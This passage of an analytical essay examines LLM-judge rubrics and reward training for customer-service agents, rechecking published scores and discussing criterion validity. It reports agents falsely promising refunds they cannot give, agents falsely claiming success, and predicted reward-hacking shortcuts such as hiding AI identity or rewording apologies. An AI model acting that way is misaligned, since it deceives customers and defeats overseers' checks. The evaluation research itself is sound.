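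| Halo effect | An agent that admits to being an AI loses points on other criteria. | A warm tone hides a repeated request for a photo. | A fluent reply gets credit for answering the question. | A voucher raises the score for tone. |
| Style over substance | A friendly claim to be human escapes notice. | Old information in new words passes as new. | A polished evasion passes as an answer. | Elegant prose scores higher than the plain language a customer needs. |
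| Self-preference | The family's usual phrases count as natural. | The family's stock phrases don't stand out. | The family's usual kind of answer seems complete. | An agent and a simulator from one family seem to match. |
| New version | "Platform" starts or stops costing a point. | The limit for "minor" repetition moves. | Reminders about a missing photo start to lose points. | The judge accepts a smaller difference in formality. |
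| Change of language | The word for "assistant" suggests a person in one language and a machine in another. | Fixed polite phrases count as repetition. | A politely indirect answer counts as evasion. | Formal and informal words for "you" add a difference that English lacks. |

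## The published scores checked against the rubric's own wording

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues print four complete food-delivery conversations with their scores. They also print the rubrics, so anyone can check the judge's scores by hand. Checking is harder because they give only the totals, not the score for each criterion.

A maximum total gets round this, because a conversation can score 28 out of 28 only if every criterion earned 2 points. A reader can go through the descriptions for 2 points and look for a reply that fails one. Lower totals allow a rougher check. If mᵢ is the highest score that the wording allows on criterion i, the total can't exceed

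ceiling = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

If the published total is above the ceiling, the judge must have awarded at least the excess points contrary to the rubric's wording. If the total is at or below the ceiling, the individual scores may be right or wrong.

The ceilings in this table come from a lenient reading of the level descriptions.

| Complaint | Communication: published | Communication: ceiling | Logic: published | Logic: ceiling |
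|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold chocolate pudding | 28 | 27 | 12 | 12 |
| Cold crepe | 27 | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| Bad meal from Koyikodan | 26 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| Bad meal from Shawarma Classic | 22 | 22 | 8 | 10 |

### Full marks for the cold pudding

The agent's fourth and fifth replies to the pudding customer both say that the agent will tell the restaurant about the cold pudding, and both end with a question that starts "Is there anything else". Full marks for content novelty (2.1) require that no reply repeats structure, sentence patterns or information, so the dialogue can earn at most 1 point on this criterion and 27 in total.

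The published score of 28 doesn't fit the rubric's definition of a 28. The repetition is harmless, though, and the mismatch is due more to the strict level description than to the judge.

The crepe conversation has a similar fault, since three replies thank the customer. It scored 27, which fits a one-point deduction for novelty. If the judge did deduct the point for novelty, it scored similar repetition differently in the two conversations.

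The pudding dialogue's logic score of 12 is also debatable. The agent earns full marks for finding out the complaint only if it asks no redundant questions. It asked whether the restaurant or the rider had sent any messages about the temperature, although the order data already included the courier's message. A strict reader would deduct a point for this, but a lenient one would accept the question because the customer might have received a message elsewhere.

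Neither total measures whether the agent told the restaurant, as this customer wanted. The agent's instructions allow it to report problems to its team, but its only recorded actions are "chat" and "voucher", so the transcript would look the same whether or not a report reached the restaurant.

### A refund the agent couldn't give

The Koyikodan customer complains about dry puttu (a steamed rice dish) and an egg curry that tasted wrong, refuses to send a photo, rejects a voucher and demands a refund. The agent eventually writes, "For now, I will proceed with your refund request." In its last reply it adds, "I will initiate the refund process immediately."

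It has no power to do this. Its instructions even explain that a reply offering a refund would contradict the action field, because there is no refund action. The judge nevertheless gave the conversation 12 out of 12 for logic, although the wording of two criteria calls for a 0:

- **Business information authenticity (2.2)** gives 0 for false promises and explicitly includes refund promises.
- **Output consistency (2.4)** gives 0 if the action doesn't fit the reply, for instance if the agent announces a voucher without issuing one. Here the agent announces a refund, and the action is "chat".

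Each is worth one point, so the score can be at most 10. The agent's hidden reasoning is also muddled. Before it first promises a refund, the agent notes that it cannot authorise compensation without evidence, then plans to tell the customer that the refund request will go through official channels. A stricter reader could deduct a third point, under fairness (2.3), because the agent gave in to pressure without seeing a photo.

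The published communication total of 26 is too high by a wider margin, 3 points. Over-promising earns 0 for promise boundary control (4.2), and false promises earn 0 for sincerity (5.2), which leaves 24 points. Novelty loses another point because the last two replies both invite the customer to send more information later in return for "other solutions", so the maximum is 23.

In their commentary, Gao and colleagues praise this agent for avoiding an unauthorised refund. They describe the promise as escalating the request for standard review, but neither reply mentions a review.

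### An honest refusal with a lower score

The Shawarma Classic customer also dislikes a meal and wants a refund. This agent truthfully answers, "I'm sorry, but I cannot directly process a refund", and repeats this when the customer insists. The conversation scored 22 for communication and 8 for logic, each 4 points lower than the conversation with the false promise.

The agent does deserve to lose points, though not for refusing. At least six criteria have grounds for a deduction.

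| Criterion | Fault |
|---|---|
| Content novelty (2.1) | Three replies ask for details or photos in similar words. |
| Question focus (2.2) | The customer says that the first reply doesn't help, and the agent responds with thanks for their patience. |
| Content substantiveness (4.1) | The agent offers "other forms of support" without ever mentioning a voucher. |
| Conciseness (5.1) | The agent explains several times that it needs more details. |
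| Sincerity (5.2) | The apologies are formulaic. |
| Sentence pattern diversity (6.1) | All seven replies consist entirely of statements. |

Taking one point off each gives exactly 22. A stricter reader could take another point each from novelty and sincerity, leaving 20. The published communication score is therefore fair, or even generous.

The published logic score of 8 also has some basis. The agent never asks what was wrong with the food, whereas the Koyikodan agent asked straight away and learned that the puttu was dry. The agent being scored also keeps the same approach as the customer gets angrier. These two faults limit the score to 10 at most, and judging them harshly would bring it down to 8.

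If both conversations scored at their ceilings, the gap in communication would shrink from 4 points to 1, and the gap in logic would disappear. Even with correct scoring, a plain sum still wouldn't put the honest agent ahead, whereas a gate for false promises would fail the Koyikodan conversation outright.

The two published examples are also a poor basis for comparing the agents, which faced different customers and used models of different sizes. In the harder mix, the agents' average logic scores were almost identical, at 10.07 for Koyikodan and 10.11 for Shawarma, but in the examples one agent scored about 2 points above its average and the other about 2 points below.

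### More charitable readings

"Initiate the refund process" might mean passing the request to colleagues who will decide. The promise would then be ambiguous rather than false, which earns 1 point under promise boundary control. Taking off another point for novelty would bring the communication total to 26, which matches the published score.

This reading works less well for logic. The agent never says someone might refuse the refund. When the customer replies to the first promise with "Fine. Just do it quickly", the agent promises to start immediately instead of correcting the misunderstanding. The rule on authenticity also excludes solutions that require staff to contact the customer later, and a review would probably require this.

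Alternatively, the judge may have scored the typical reply instead of the worst one. Four of the six Koyikodan replies contain no promise of a refund, and the communication rubric doesn't specify how to combine good and bad replies. But the logic rubric gives 0 if a response "contains" a refund promise, so this can't easily explain 12 out of 12.

Finally, someone may have edited the transcripts after the judge scored them. The Shawarma conversation has no turn 3, and from then on the customer's message and the agent's answer share a turn number. The Koyikodan order number ends in 123456, which looks like a placeholder. These may be harmless results of anonymisation or retyping. But if the editing also changed the replies, the judge may have scored a more careful statement about the refund than the published one.

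### Promises in the turn-by-turn scores

Another appendix shows how the training judge scored seven replies to a customer whose order was late. Each reply received 0, 50 or 100 on each of four principles. A reply gets a 0 for general quality if it makes even one false promise or offers one thing the agent has no power to do. The examples are promises that the company will redeliver or that a manager will call.

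| What the agent writes | General quality: published | General quality: according to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The order is on its way out, and an update will follow when it leaves the restaurant. | 100 | 0 |
| Refunds are possible only for a significant problem. | 100 | 0 or 100 |
| The complaint will go to a manager. | 100 | 0 or 100 |
| A refund will come as soon as possible. | 0 | 0 |

The promised update is the clearest error. The agent's instructions allow it to respond only in the current chat and forbid it from saying it will contact the customer. The agent also has no apparent basis for its claim about the order, since it hasn't asked for any details. Correcting this score would lower the average for general quality across the seven replies from 86 to 71.

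The other two high scores are debatable. The statement about refunds implies a power that the agent lacks, but the agent makes it to refuse a refund. Sending a complaint to a manager is a smaller commitment than promising a call, and could count as reporting the complaint to the team. The printed scoring prompt also doesn't list everything the agent can and cannot do, so the judge's input may not have included the fact that later updates were impossible.

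The judge gave the reply that promised a refund 0 on all four principles, but the printed explanation is about giving in to an unreasonable demand. It doesn't show that the judge identified the promise as false. The 0 for general quality could also reflect a poor overall assessment of the reply.

### How common such errors are

These examples prove that the published scores contain errors, but not how common the errors are. The four complete conversations were hand-picked from a test of about 4,800 (240 for each of ten agents with each of two customer mixes).

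The judge was probably routinely lenient about repetition, since the best agent's average implies that it got full marks for content novelty in at least 43% of its conversations with the harder customers. No similar calculation is possible for false promises.

Tests of other judges suggest that false promises are easy to miss. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and planted one known fault at a time in correct runs. A small judge, told to check each step, found every fault of the four types that left the agent's reply unchanged, and it raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. Other runs ended with one of four invented promises. The judge flagged one promise every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. The test used only four promise sentences and one small model, so it is weak evidence about typical error rates, but it shows that a judge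 can check an agent's actions carefully and still miss its false promises.

Stronger models do better. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 318 service conversations with planted rule violations. GPT-5 detected 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, and Gemini 3 Pro detected 91% to 95%. The researchers had looked for violations that another judge missed, so ordinary ones should be easier to detect. GPT-5 accepted some violations that resembled the right behaviour, and it faulted some replies that followed the rules because it invented requirements.

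*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports the closest parallel to the two refund conversations. Among 1,730 failed airline, retail and telecom conversations, the agent falsely claimed success in 616 and admitted failure or handed over in 753. Three judges rated the conversations with confident claims as less likely to be failures, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges correctly recognized that the honest agents hadn't completed the task, but they wrongly believed the agents that claimed success. The best judge scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be less easily misled.

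Finding the rate for the food-delivery agents would require comparing their messages with their actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) does this for 3,120 banking episodes. Two judges from different model families looked for messages that claimed an action the agent hadn't taken, and the author checked 100 episodes without seeing the judges' labels.

The food-delivery case is simpler, because no refund promise can be true. A program could find every reply that mentions a refund, and a person could separate promises from refusals. Gao and colleagues have released their code and data. If the release includes the scored conversations, anyone could count how many contain a refund promise but still received full marks for logic. Finding none in a random sample of 240 would suggest a rate below about 1.2%.

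## Training an agent on rubric scores

Gao and colleagues trained their food-delivery agent on scores for single replies, using four principles instead of the 28-point rubric.

### From four principles to one number

For each training case, the agent holds four complete dialogues with the same simulated customer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct plays the customer and is also the training judge, scoring every reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on each principle.

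| Principle | What earns 1 | What earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | An approach that suits this type of customer | For a hostile customer, needless questions or compensation before anyone has established fault |
| Stage | Whatever the conversation needs next, such as a question or a solution | Compensation before the facts are clear, or more apologies once they are |
| General quality | One or two fresh, factual sentences | Three or more sentences, repeated phrasing or a false promise |
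| Scenario rules | A voucher only when the evidence supports it | A premature voucher, a second voucher or an admission of fault without proof |

The program first combines the scores s for reply t, using weights w:

rubric(t) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

It then adds the customer's final satisfaction and subtracts a penalty λ if the reply issues a voucher:

reward(t) = satisfaction + rubric(t) − λ × voucher(t),

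where voucher(t) is 1 or 0. Finally, it compares the reward with those of the other replies:

signal(t) = (reward(t) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. The method is a variant of GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

Every reply in a dialogue gets the same satisfaction score, so a clumsy reply gets credit if the customer ends up happy. The rubric scores can separate good replies from bad ones within the dialogue, but each score counts only for its own reply. For example, a careful question in the second reply gets no rubric credit for making a good solution possible in the fifth.

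The published settings list only three weights, each 0.25, for the four principles. If all four have this weight, the rubric part of the reward runs from 0 to 1. If the program left one out, the maximum is 0.75, and readers can't tell which one is missing.

The penalty λ starts at 0 and can rise to 5. After each training step, the program calculates e, the difference between the actual voucher rate and the 30% target, and updates the penalty:

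new λ = λ + K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of e so far) + K₃ × (change in e),

where the Ks are fixed constants. The penalty therefore responds to current overspending, past overspending and the trend. At λ = 1, issuing a voucher costs a reply as much as dropping from full marks to 0 on all four principles, assuming that each has a weight of 0.25.

### Four replies and one wrong score

Suppose the customer with the cold soup writes, "The photo's already attached. Can I have a voucher?" For simplicity, each of the four dialogues contains one reply, the customers are equally satisfied, and no reply issues a voucher yet. All four replies score 1 on every principle except stage.

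| Reply | Correct stage score | Signal with correct scores | Signal if the judge gives B a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Thanks, I can see it. Would a 5-unit voucher be all right?" | 1 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| B: "Thanks, I can see it. How soon after delivery did you open the soup?" | 0.5 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| C: "I'm so sorry about your soup." | 0 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| D: "Cold soup is awful. My apologies." | 0 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

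If the scores are correct, training slightly encourages B, which moves the complaint forward without answering the question. If the judge fails to use the middle score and gives B a 0, training discourages B as strongly as it discourages the empty apologies.

If a lenient judge gave all four replies a 1 for stage and their satisfaction scores were also equal, their rewards would be identical, every signal would be 0, and the agent would learn nothing from the rubric. If the satisfaction scores differed, they alone would determine which reply to encourage.

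Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of differences between rewards. Whenever three of four rewards are equal, the remaining reply gets a signal of +1.73 or −1.73, whether the gap is 0.125 or 1. A small judging error can therefore affect training as much as a false promise. Real dialogues have more replies and different satisfaction scores, which should reduce the effect of such errors.

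Ties are common in practice. When Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained models on yes-or-no criteria in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 52.3% to 80.5% of the criteria, depending on the dataset and model, got the same verdict for every sampled reply in a group. Such criteria don't help to tell the replies apart when the verdicts are simply added up.

### What the turn-level judge contributed

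Gao and colleagues trained versions of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter agent with parts of the reward removed to find out what each part did. The agent trained on the full reward had a logic score of 10.07 with the harder customers. Removing the turn-level judge lowered the logic score to 9.56. Rewarding only the judge's conversational norms, without counting satisfaction or voucher costs, raised logic to 10.21 but lowered satisfaction from 2.74 to 2.42 out of 5.

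The drop in logic is about twice the standard deviation of the complete agent's three test scores (0.25), so the judge probably helped the agent follow procedure. The rise to 10.21 is too small to distinguish from chance. The fall in satisfaction is clearer, at about three standard deviations. But these standard deviations measure only variation between tests, and a second training run could differ by more.

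The agent trained only on conversational norms issued vouchers in 41.2% of dialogues, against 30.8% for the complete version, even though the scenario principle penalises premature vouchers. A judge that sees one dialogue can assess whether a voucher is justified, but not whether the company has already issued too many, so the penalty λ accounts for the total. When the penalty was fixed instead of adjustable, the voucher rate fell to 24.6% and satisfaction fell to 2.52.

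### How much of the gain comes from overlap

Gao and colleagues compared the trained agent with the same model fine-tuned on about 2,000 service dialogues. For the smaller agent, reward training raised the communication score by 1.97 points over fine-tuning, and for the larger one by 2.80. Part of this gain may come from learning the test's taste, because the general quality principle rewards several things that the 28-point rubric also rewards:

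- brevity, under conciseness (5.1);
- fresh wording, under content novelty (2.1) and sentence pattern diversity (6.1);
- the absence of false promises, under promise boundary control (4.2) and sincerity (5.2).

These five criteria are worth 10 points. The three on brevity and fresh wording are worth 6, so an agent could gain 2 or 3 points by learning only to be brief and vary its phrasing. That might still be an improvement, since customers dislike copied replies too, but the score alone can't show whether they would notice the difference. If general quality was the principle without a weight, the training didn't directly reward brevity, and the overlap explains much less.

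Removing the turn-level judge removes all four principles at once, so it can't settle the question. A better control would be a second agent trained with the same starting model, customers and settings, but with the clauses on brevity and fresh wording removed from the judge's rubric. People who haven't seen either rubric would then compare the two agents' dialogues without knowing which agent wrote each one. If the original agent scored higher on the 28-point rubric but people had no preference, its extra points would reflect what that rubric rewards, not a difference people care about.

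Publishing the fourteen scores separately would be cheaper. A gain confined to novelty, conciseness and sentence patterns would be suspicious, though not proof.

### Shortcuts an agent could learn

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. The table lists likely shortcuts for an agent trained directly on four criteria from the 28-point rubric. The shortcuts are predictions, since Gao and colleagues used that rubric only for testing.

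| Criterion | Predicted shortcut | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Identity declaration avoidance (1.1) | The agent avoids words such as "AI" and "system", even when the customer asks. | Disclosure falls in tests where customers ask whether the agent is human. |
| Content novelty (2.1) | The agent apologises again in new words. | Word overlap falls, but the number of apologies doesn't. |
| Question focus (2.2) | The agent drops an unresolved issue once the customer mentions something else. | More dialogues end with open points. |
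| Language style matching (3.1) | The agent copies slang, mistakes or anger. | Courtesy varies with how the customer writes. |

The prediction about apologies has the most support, because the training judge gave full marks for general quality to the three reworded apologies mentioned earlier. This shows that the loophole existed, but not that the agent learned to use it. The stage principle discourages the agent from using the loophole, as long as the judge recognises apology loops.

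The training reward may also have encouraged false refund promises. A voucher incurs the penalty λ, but a refund promise doesn't, because it doesn't count as an action. The simulated customer may be more satisfied with a promise and never finds out that no money arrives. If the judge penalizes the false promise only under general quality, the reply loses only 0.25.

The agent that twice promised a refund in the Koyikodan conversation had been trained this way. One conversation can't show that the training caused the promises, since a model without this training might make them too. Counting refund promises before and after training would test this directly.

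### Measured cases from rubric training

An agent's scores on its training rubric can improve while its results elsewhere get worse. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical questions using fixed rubrics and tested them before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical cases from the same collection (average points) | 13.04 | 15.82 | 18.52 | 20.47 |
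| Medical questions with unfamiliar rubrics (average points) | 12.35 | 11.41 | 15.94 | 16.16 |
| General conversation, first turn (1–10) | 7.50 | 6.04 | 7.96 | 7.25 |
| General conversation, second turn (1–10) | 6.44 | 4.01 | 7.43 | 6.63 |

The smaller model improved on the kind of rubric used in training but got worse at other medical questions and much worse at the second turn of a conversation. The declines may come from forgetting caused by narrow training rather than from exploitation of the rubric. A company that looked only at the medical score would have missed them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes are uncertain.

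A gain in rubric score can also shrink under a different judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on instruction-following prompts, holding out 81 of the 402 for validation. The training judge's average score on those 81 rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When the researchers generated new replies and scored them with a different judge, the gain was only 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

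The new replies may account for some of the difference. The original gain was probably also a little too high, because the researchers measured it on the same 81 prompts they had used to choose the best of ten saved versions. Scores improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria on content and facts remained unresolved. A complaints agent with that pattern would write more polished replies without offering better solutions.

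### Changing what the reward measures

Researchers have tried to improve rubric rewards in several ways. Ding and colleagues change the rubric during training. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the credit for one criterion depend on other criteria. Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with an item response model. The table shows each method's change compared with fixed rubrics or a plain weighted sum. The scales differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

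| Remedy | Model trained | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rubrics | Qwen3-4B | Average points on hard medical cases | +5.0 |
| Changing rubrics | Qwen3-8B | Average points on hard medical cases | +2.5 |
| Dependent criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Average score on medical, writing and legal tests | +6.2 |
| Dependent criteria | Llama-3.1-8B | Average score on medical, writing and legal tests | +7.3 |
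| Item response weighting | Qwen3.5-4B | Percentage of criteria met | +1.7 |
| Item response weighting | Llama-3.1-8B | Percentage of criteria met | +0.1 |
| Item response weighting | Qwen3.5-2B | Percentage of criteria met | −0.2 |

In Ding and colleagues' system, the rubrics change during training. One copy of a model writes several answers to each question, and another copy writes several rubrics. A judge scores every answer with every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score. The copy that writes rubrics gets a higher reward when its criteria distinguish between the answers, cover different qualities, resemble a reference rubric and help the model improve its answers. As the answers get better, the criteria should become more demanding, which avoids tied scores.

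This largely prevented the damage to general conversation. The smaller model scored 7.11 on the second turn, compared with 4.01 after training on fixed rubrics. Without the reference rubric it scored only 4.84, so changing the criteria isn't enough unless they are tied to what people want. On the medical cases, the smaller model scored 5.92 points with a competing method that also updates rubrics during training, compared with 15.82 with fixed rubrics.

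**Dependent criteria.** Lv and colleagues reduce the credit for a criterion if a condition it depends on isn't met. With one such condition,

adjusted score = own score × (c + (1 − c) × r),

where c is the adjusted score for the condition, and r is the share of credit that remains if the condition fails completely. They set r to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 if the criterion then doesn't apply at all.

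A hypothetical rubric scores replies on accuracy, usefulness and tone. A warm reply with a false refund promise scores 0, 1 and 1, while an accurate, useful but stiff reply scores 1, 1 and 0. A plain average gives both 0.67. If credit for usefulness depends strongly on accuracy and credit for tone depends on it weakly, the false promise cuts the warm reply's usefulness score to 0.2 and its tone score to 0.6. Its average falls to 0.27, while the stiff reply's stays at 0.67.

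A strict gate, which removes all dependent credit, did worse in training than a plain sum (64.0 against 66.4 with Qwen2.5-7B). Lv and colleagues argue that strict gates are brittle when judges make mistakes. A gate for false promises may therefore suit a final test better than a training reward. The results are averaged over three training runs, so they are more dependable than most in this area, but none of the tests involved customer service.

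In item response weighting, Yazdani and colleagues train a network to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good replies from bad ones. The reward is the quality level that best explains the pattern of verdicts. Two replies that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards, which reduces ties.

The gain appeared with only one of three models, and each result comes from one training run. The method also assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality. This assumption fits the 28-point rubric poorly, because telling a customer the truth can improve question focus and lower the identity score. The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of judging. Judging only the most informative half of the criteria gave results within 0.1 points of those from a plain sum of all the criteria.

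### A different judge for the final test

Scoring an agent with a second judge can show how much of its improvement depends on the training judge's preferences, though it doesn't stop the agent from learning them. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, trained emotional-support agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. A separate model wrote a new rubric for each turn, with changing weights for understanding the user, acknowledging feelings and helping the user move forward.

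The researchers then tested the agents with three other judges. The table shows scores on EMPA, a test of empathy that takes account of each user's personality.

| Test judge | Best earlier method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.10 | 95.77 | 43.67 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.11 | 83.54 | 55.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.42 | 38.44 | 13.02 |

All three judges found a large improvement, so the agents hadn't merely learned what one judge scores highly. But the size of the gain varied more than fourfold between judges. With DeepSeek as the only judge, the agent would have seemed nearly perfect, while GPT-5.5 still scored it below 40. All three judges may also reward qualities that people don't value.

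Gao and colleagues partly took this precaution. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate the customers in their tests, and satisfaction still improved with this change of simulator. Readers can't check whether the judge for the communication score also changed, because the paper doesn't name it.

### OlaMind's case-by-case rubrics and its live test

Gao and colleagues at ByteDance used a model to write separate rubrics for individual customer-service cases. They call their training method OlaMind and their benchmark OlaBench. The model reads the service policy and several possible replies, then lists what a good reply to this customer should do. Desired behaviours have weights from 1 to 5, and faults have weights of −1 or −2. For the soup complaint, "confirms that the photo has arrived" might be worth 3 points and "asks for the photo again" −2.

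The agent is trained in two rounds of reward learning. In the first, it learns from the case rubrics and from scores for dialogue quality, policy compliance and use of software tools. The second adds rewards for avoiding risky statements, invented facts and banned terms, along with a length penalty that doesn't require a judge. The penalty is zero up to a reference length, then rises linearly to 1 over a set margin. If the reference is 40 words and the margin is 20, a 50-word reply loses 0.5.

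The best agent scored 83.64 out of 100 on OlaBench, compared with 70.84 for Gemini 3 Pro. Without the case rubrics in the later round, it scored 81.88, so the rubrics helped a little. But the benchmark isn't independent of the training. The researchers built the best agent from the same commercial model that judged service quality, and the rewards for avoiding risks and invented facts used the benchmark's detectors.

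The ByteDance researchers argue that checks against human labels rule out circularity. On 5,000 labelled cases, the detectors were right 91.7% of the time about risks and 82.6% of the time about invented facts. This is reassuring for ordinary replies, but an agent trained against a detector may learn to make the kinds of error the detector misses, and the labelled cases may not contain those errors.

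OlaBench also shows that a model's quality score can rise despite a serious fault. Before reward learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on replies modelled on expert dialogues. Its dialogue quality score rose from 3.28 to 3.81 out of 5, but the share of replies with invented facts also rose, from 23.7% to 43.9%. The first round of reward learning raised the quality score to 4.25 but still left invented facts in 38.1% of replies. That share fell to 19.7% only after a later round penalised invented facts directly.

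The live test is stronger evidence than the benchmark because real customers decided whether a conversation had resolved their problem. The company randomly assigned users to its existing language-model agent or an OlaMind agent.

| Setting | Version | Conversations | Change in resolution rate | Change in transfers to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | Fine-tuned only | 5,000 | +11.79% | −2.55% |
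| Community support | Full training | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
| Livestream support | Fine-tuned only | 17,600 | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Livestream support | Full training | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |

All four comparisons with the existing agent were statistically significant. The researchers don't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The fully trained agent also needed over 20% fewer turns. Staff who checked its live conversations found invented facts in fewer than 10% of them.

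The fully trained version improved resolution more than twice as much as fine-tuning alone, which suggests that training on judges' scores helped real customers. This comparison doesn't show how much the case rubrics contributed, because the full training also included new fine-tuning data and several other rewards. To measure that, the company would have to assign some users to an agent trained without those rubrics.

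## Whether higher scores mean better service

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outside result, such as a resolved complaint, a sale or a customer who doesn't need to get in touch again. The ByteDance researchers measured such a result in OlaMind's live test, but for the 28-point rubric, Gao and colleagues report only satisfaction scores from simulated customers.

### Why agreement with people isn't enough

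Researchers usually check a judge against human raters. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a test of complaint handling, compared five candidate judges with three people who scored 200 dialogues. This measures how closely a judge agrees with people, but they could agree and both be wrong about whether the customer got help.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found that higher satisfaction scores may not mean better service. Agents handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers, and an automatic check, independent of the satisfaction ratings, determined whether each task had succeeded. Three people who didn't know the results rated 150 of the conversations. Two model judges matched their satisfaction ratings closely, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. Yet the agents had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the people rated as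 satisfying, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%).

Only 40 conversations counted as satisfying, and the raters were outsiders, whereas a real customer would eventually notice a missing refund. But a company that checked its judge only against such raters would have approved a score that contained no information about success.

A judge with a different rubric did better. It was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was instructed to consider whether the agent had resolved the task. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that test. Its average scores also ranked 25 agents almost in order of success rate (a correlation of 0.94). However, companies often have to choose between versions whose success rates are within 10 percentage points of each other, and for agents that close, the judge scored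 the worse one higher 31% of the time.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence that people tend to confuse.

| What researchers compare | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Judge and human scores for the same replies | Whether the judge agrees with people |
| Scores and human preferences for different models | Whether the judge ranks models as people do |
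| Scores and results for individual users | Whether a change affects the result only through the score |
| Changes in score and changes in results over many updates | Whether an update that raises the score is likely to improve results |

A company that wants to release an update without a live test needs the fourth kind. Good agreement with people can't replace it, because a small difference in how the judge treats two versions can reverse the result. Suppose a judge passes 90% of an old agent's good replies and fails 95% of its bad ones. An update raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65% but changes their style, and the judge now passes only 87% of the good ones while still failing 95% of the bad ones. The share of replies it passes falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, even though the update is better and the judge grades about nine in ten replies correctly for both versions.

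### Ten agents and their simulated customers

The main results table in Gao and colleagues' paper gives averages for the harder customer mix, which allow a rough check of the 28-point rubric.

| Agent | Communication score (0–28) | Simulated satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward training | 27.43 | 3.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.67 | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward training | 26.12 | 2.74 |
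| GPT-4.1 | 25.29 | 1.91 |
| LongCat-Flash | 25.12 | 2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 24.63 | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 24.15 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.75 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.89 | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.50 | 2.13 |

All ten communication scores are at least 80% of the maximum, although the lowest-scoring agent kept to the required format and basic rules in only 53% of its conversations. The simulated customers gave lower scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 earned 95% of the communication points but an average satisfaction of only 1.96 out of 5. Among the published conversations, the one about the cold pudding scored higher for communication than the one about the crepe (28 versus 27) but lower for satisfaction (3 versus 4).

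The correlation between communication scores x and satisfaction scores y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For the eight agents without the paper's reward training, this is 0.101 / √(12.886 × 0.168), or about 0.07. Adding the two reward-trained agents gives 3.770 / √(22.960 × 1.520), or about 0.64.

The higher figure is weak evidence for the rubric. The training rewarded satisfaction directly and overlapped with the rubric, so those two agents should do well on both measures whether or not one causes the other. Schultzberg constructs an extreme case in which score and result are unrelated within each of two groups of updates, but the pooled data have a squared correlation of 0.81. Pooling can produce such a correlation whenever the groups differ on average in both measures.

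The lower correlation doesn't prove that the rubric is useless either. The 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.74 with eight agents, and from 0.01 to 0.90 with ten. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the agents as independent, when six of the ten are versions of two models. A test would need about 29 independent agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The eight agents' satisfaction scores also lie within half a point of each other, which tends to hide any relationship. In the easier customer mix, the correlation for these eight agents is about 0.30.

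Comparing each Qwen2.5 agent with its own earlier version is closer to the comparison a company would make. Fine-tuning raised the communication score by similar amounts for the smaller and larger models (1.65 and 1.74), but satisfaction fell by 0.13 for the smaller model and rose by 0.27 for the larger. Reward training then raised both measures for both models. Both measures therefore rose in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three involved reward training, which included satisfaction in its target.

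Satisfaction is also a language model's opinion, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer and rated the agents, including itself. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and gave more favourable ratings. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. DeepSeek-V3.1, a close relative of the model Gao and colleagues used, was the most similar to real people. It scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity, whereas separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Gao and colleagues' simulated customers gave low ratings, so they don't seem too generous, but real customers might still rank the agents differently.

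### Sixty sales conversations

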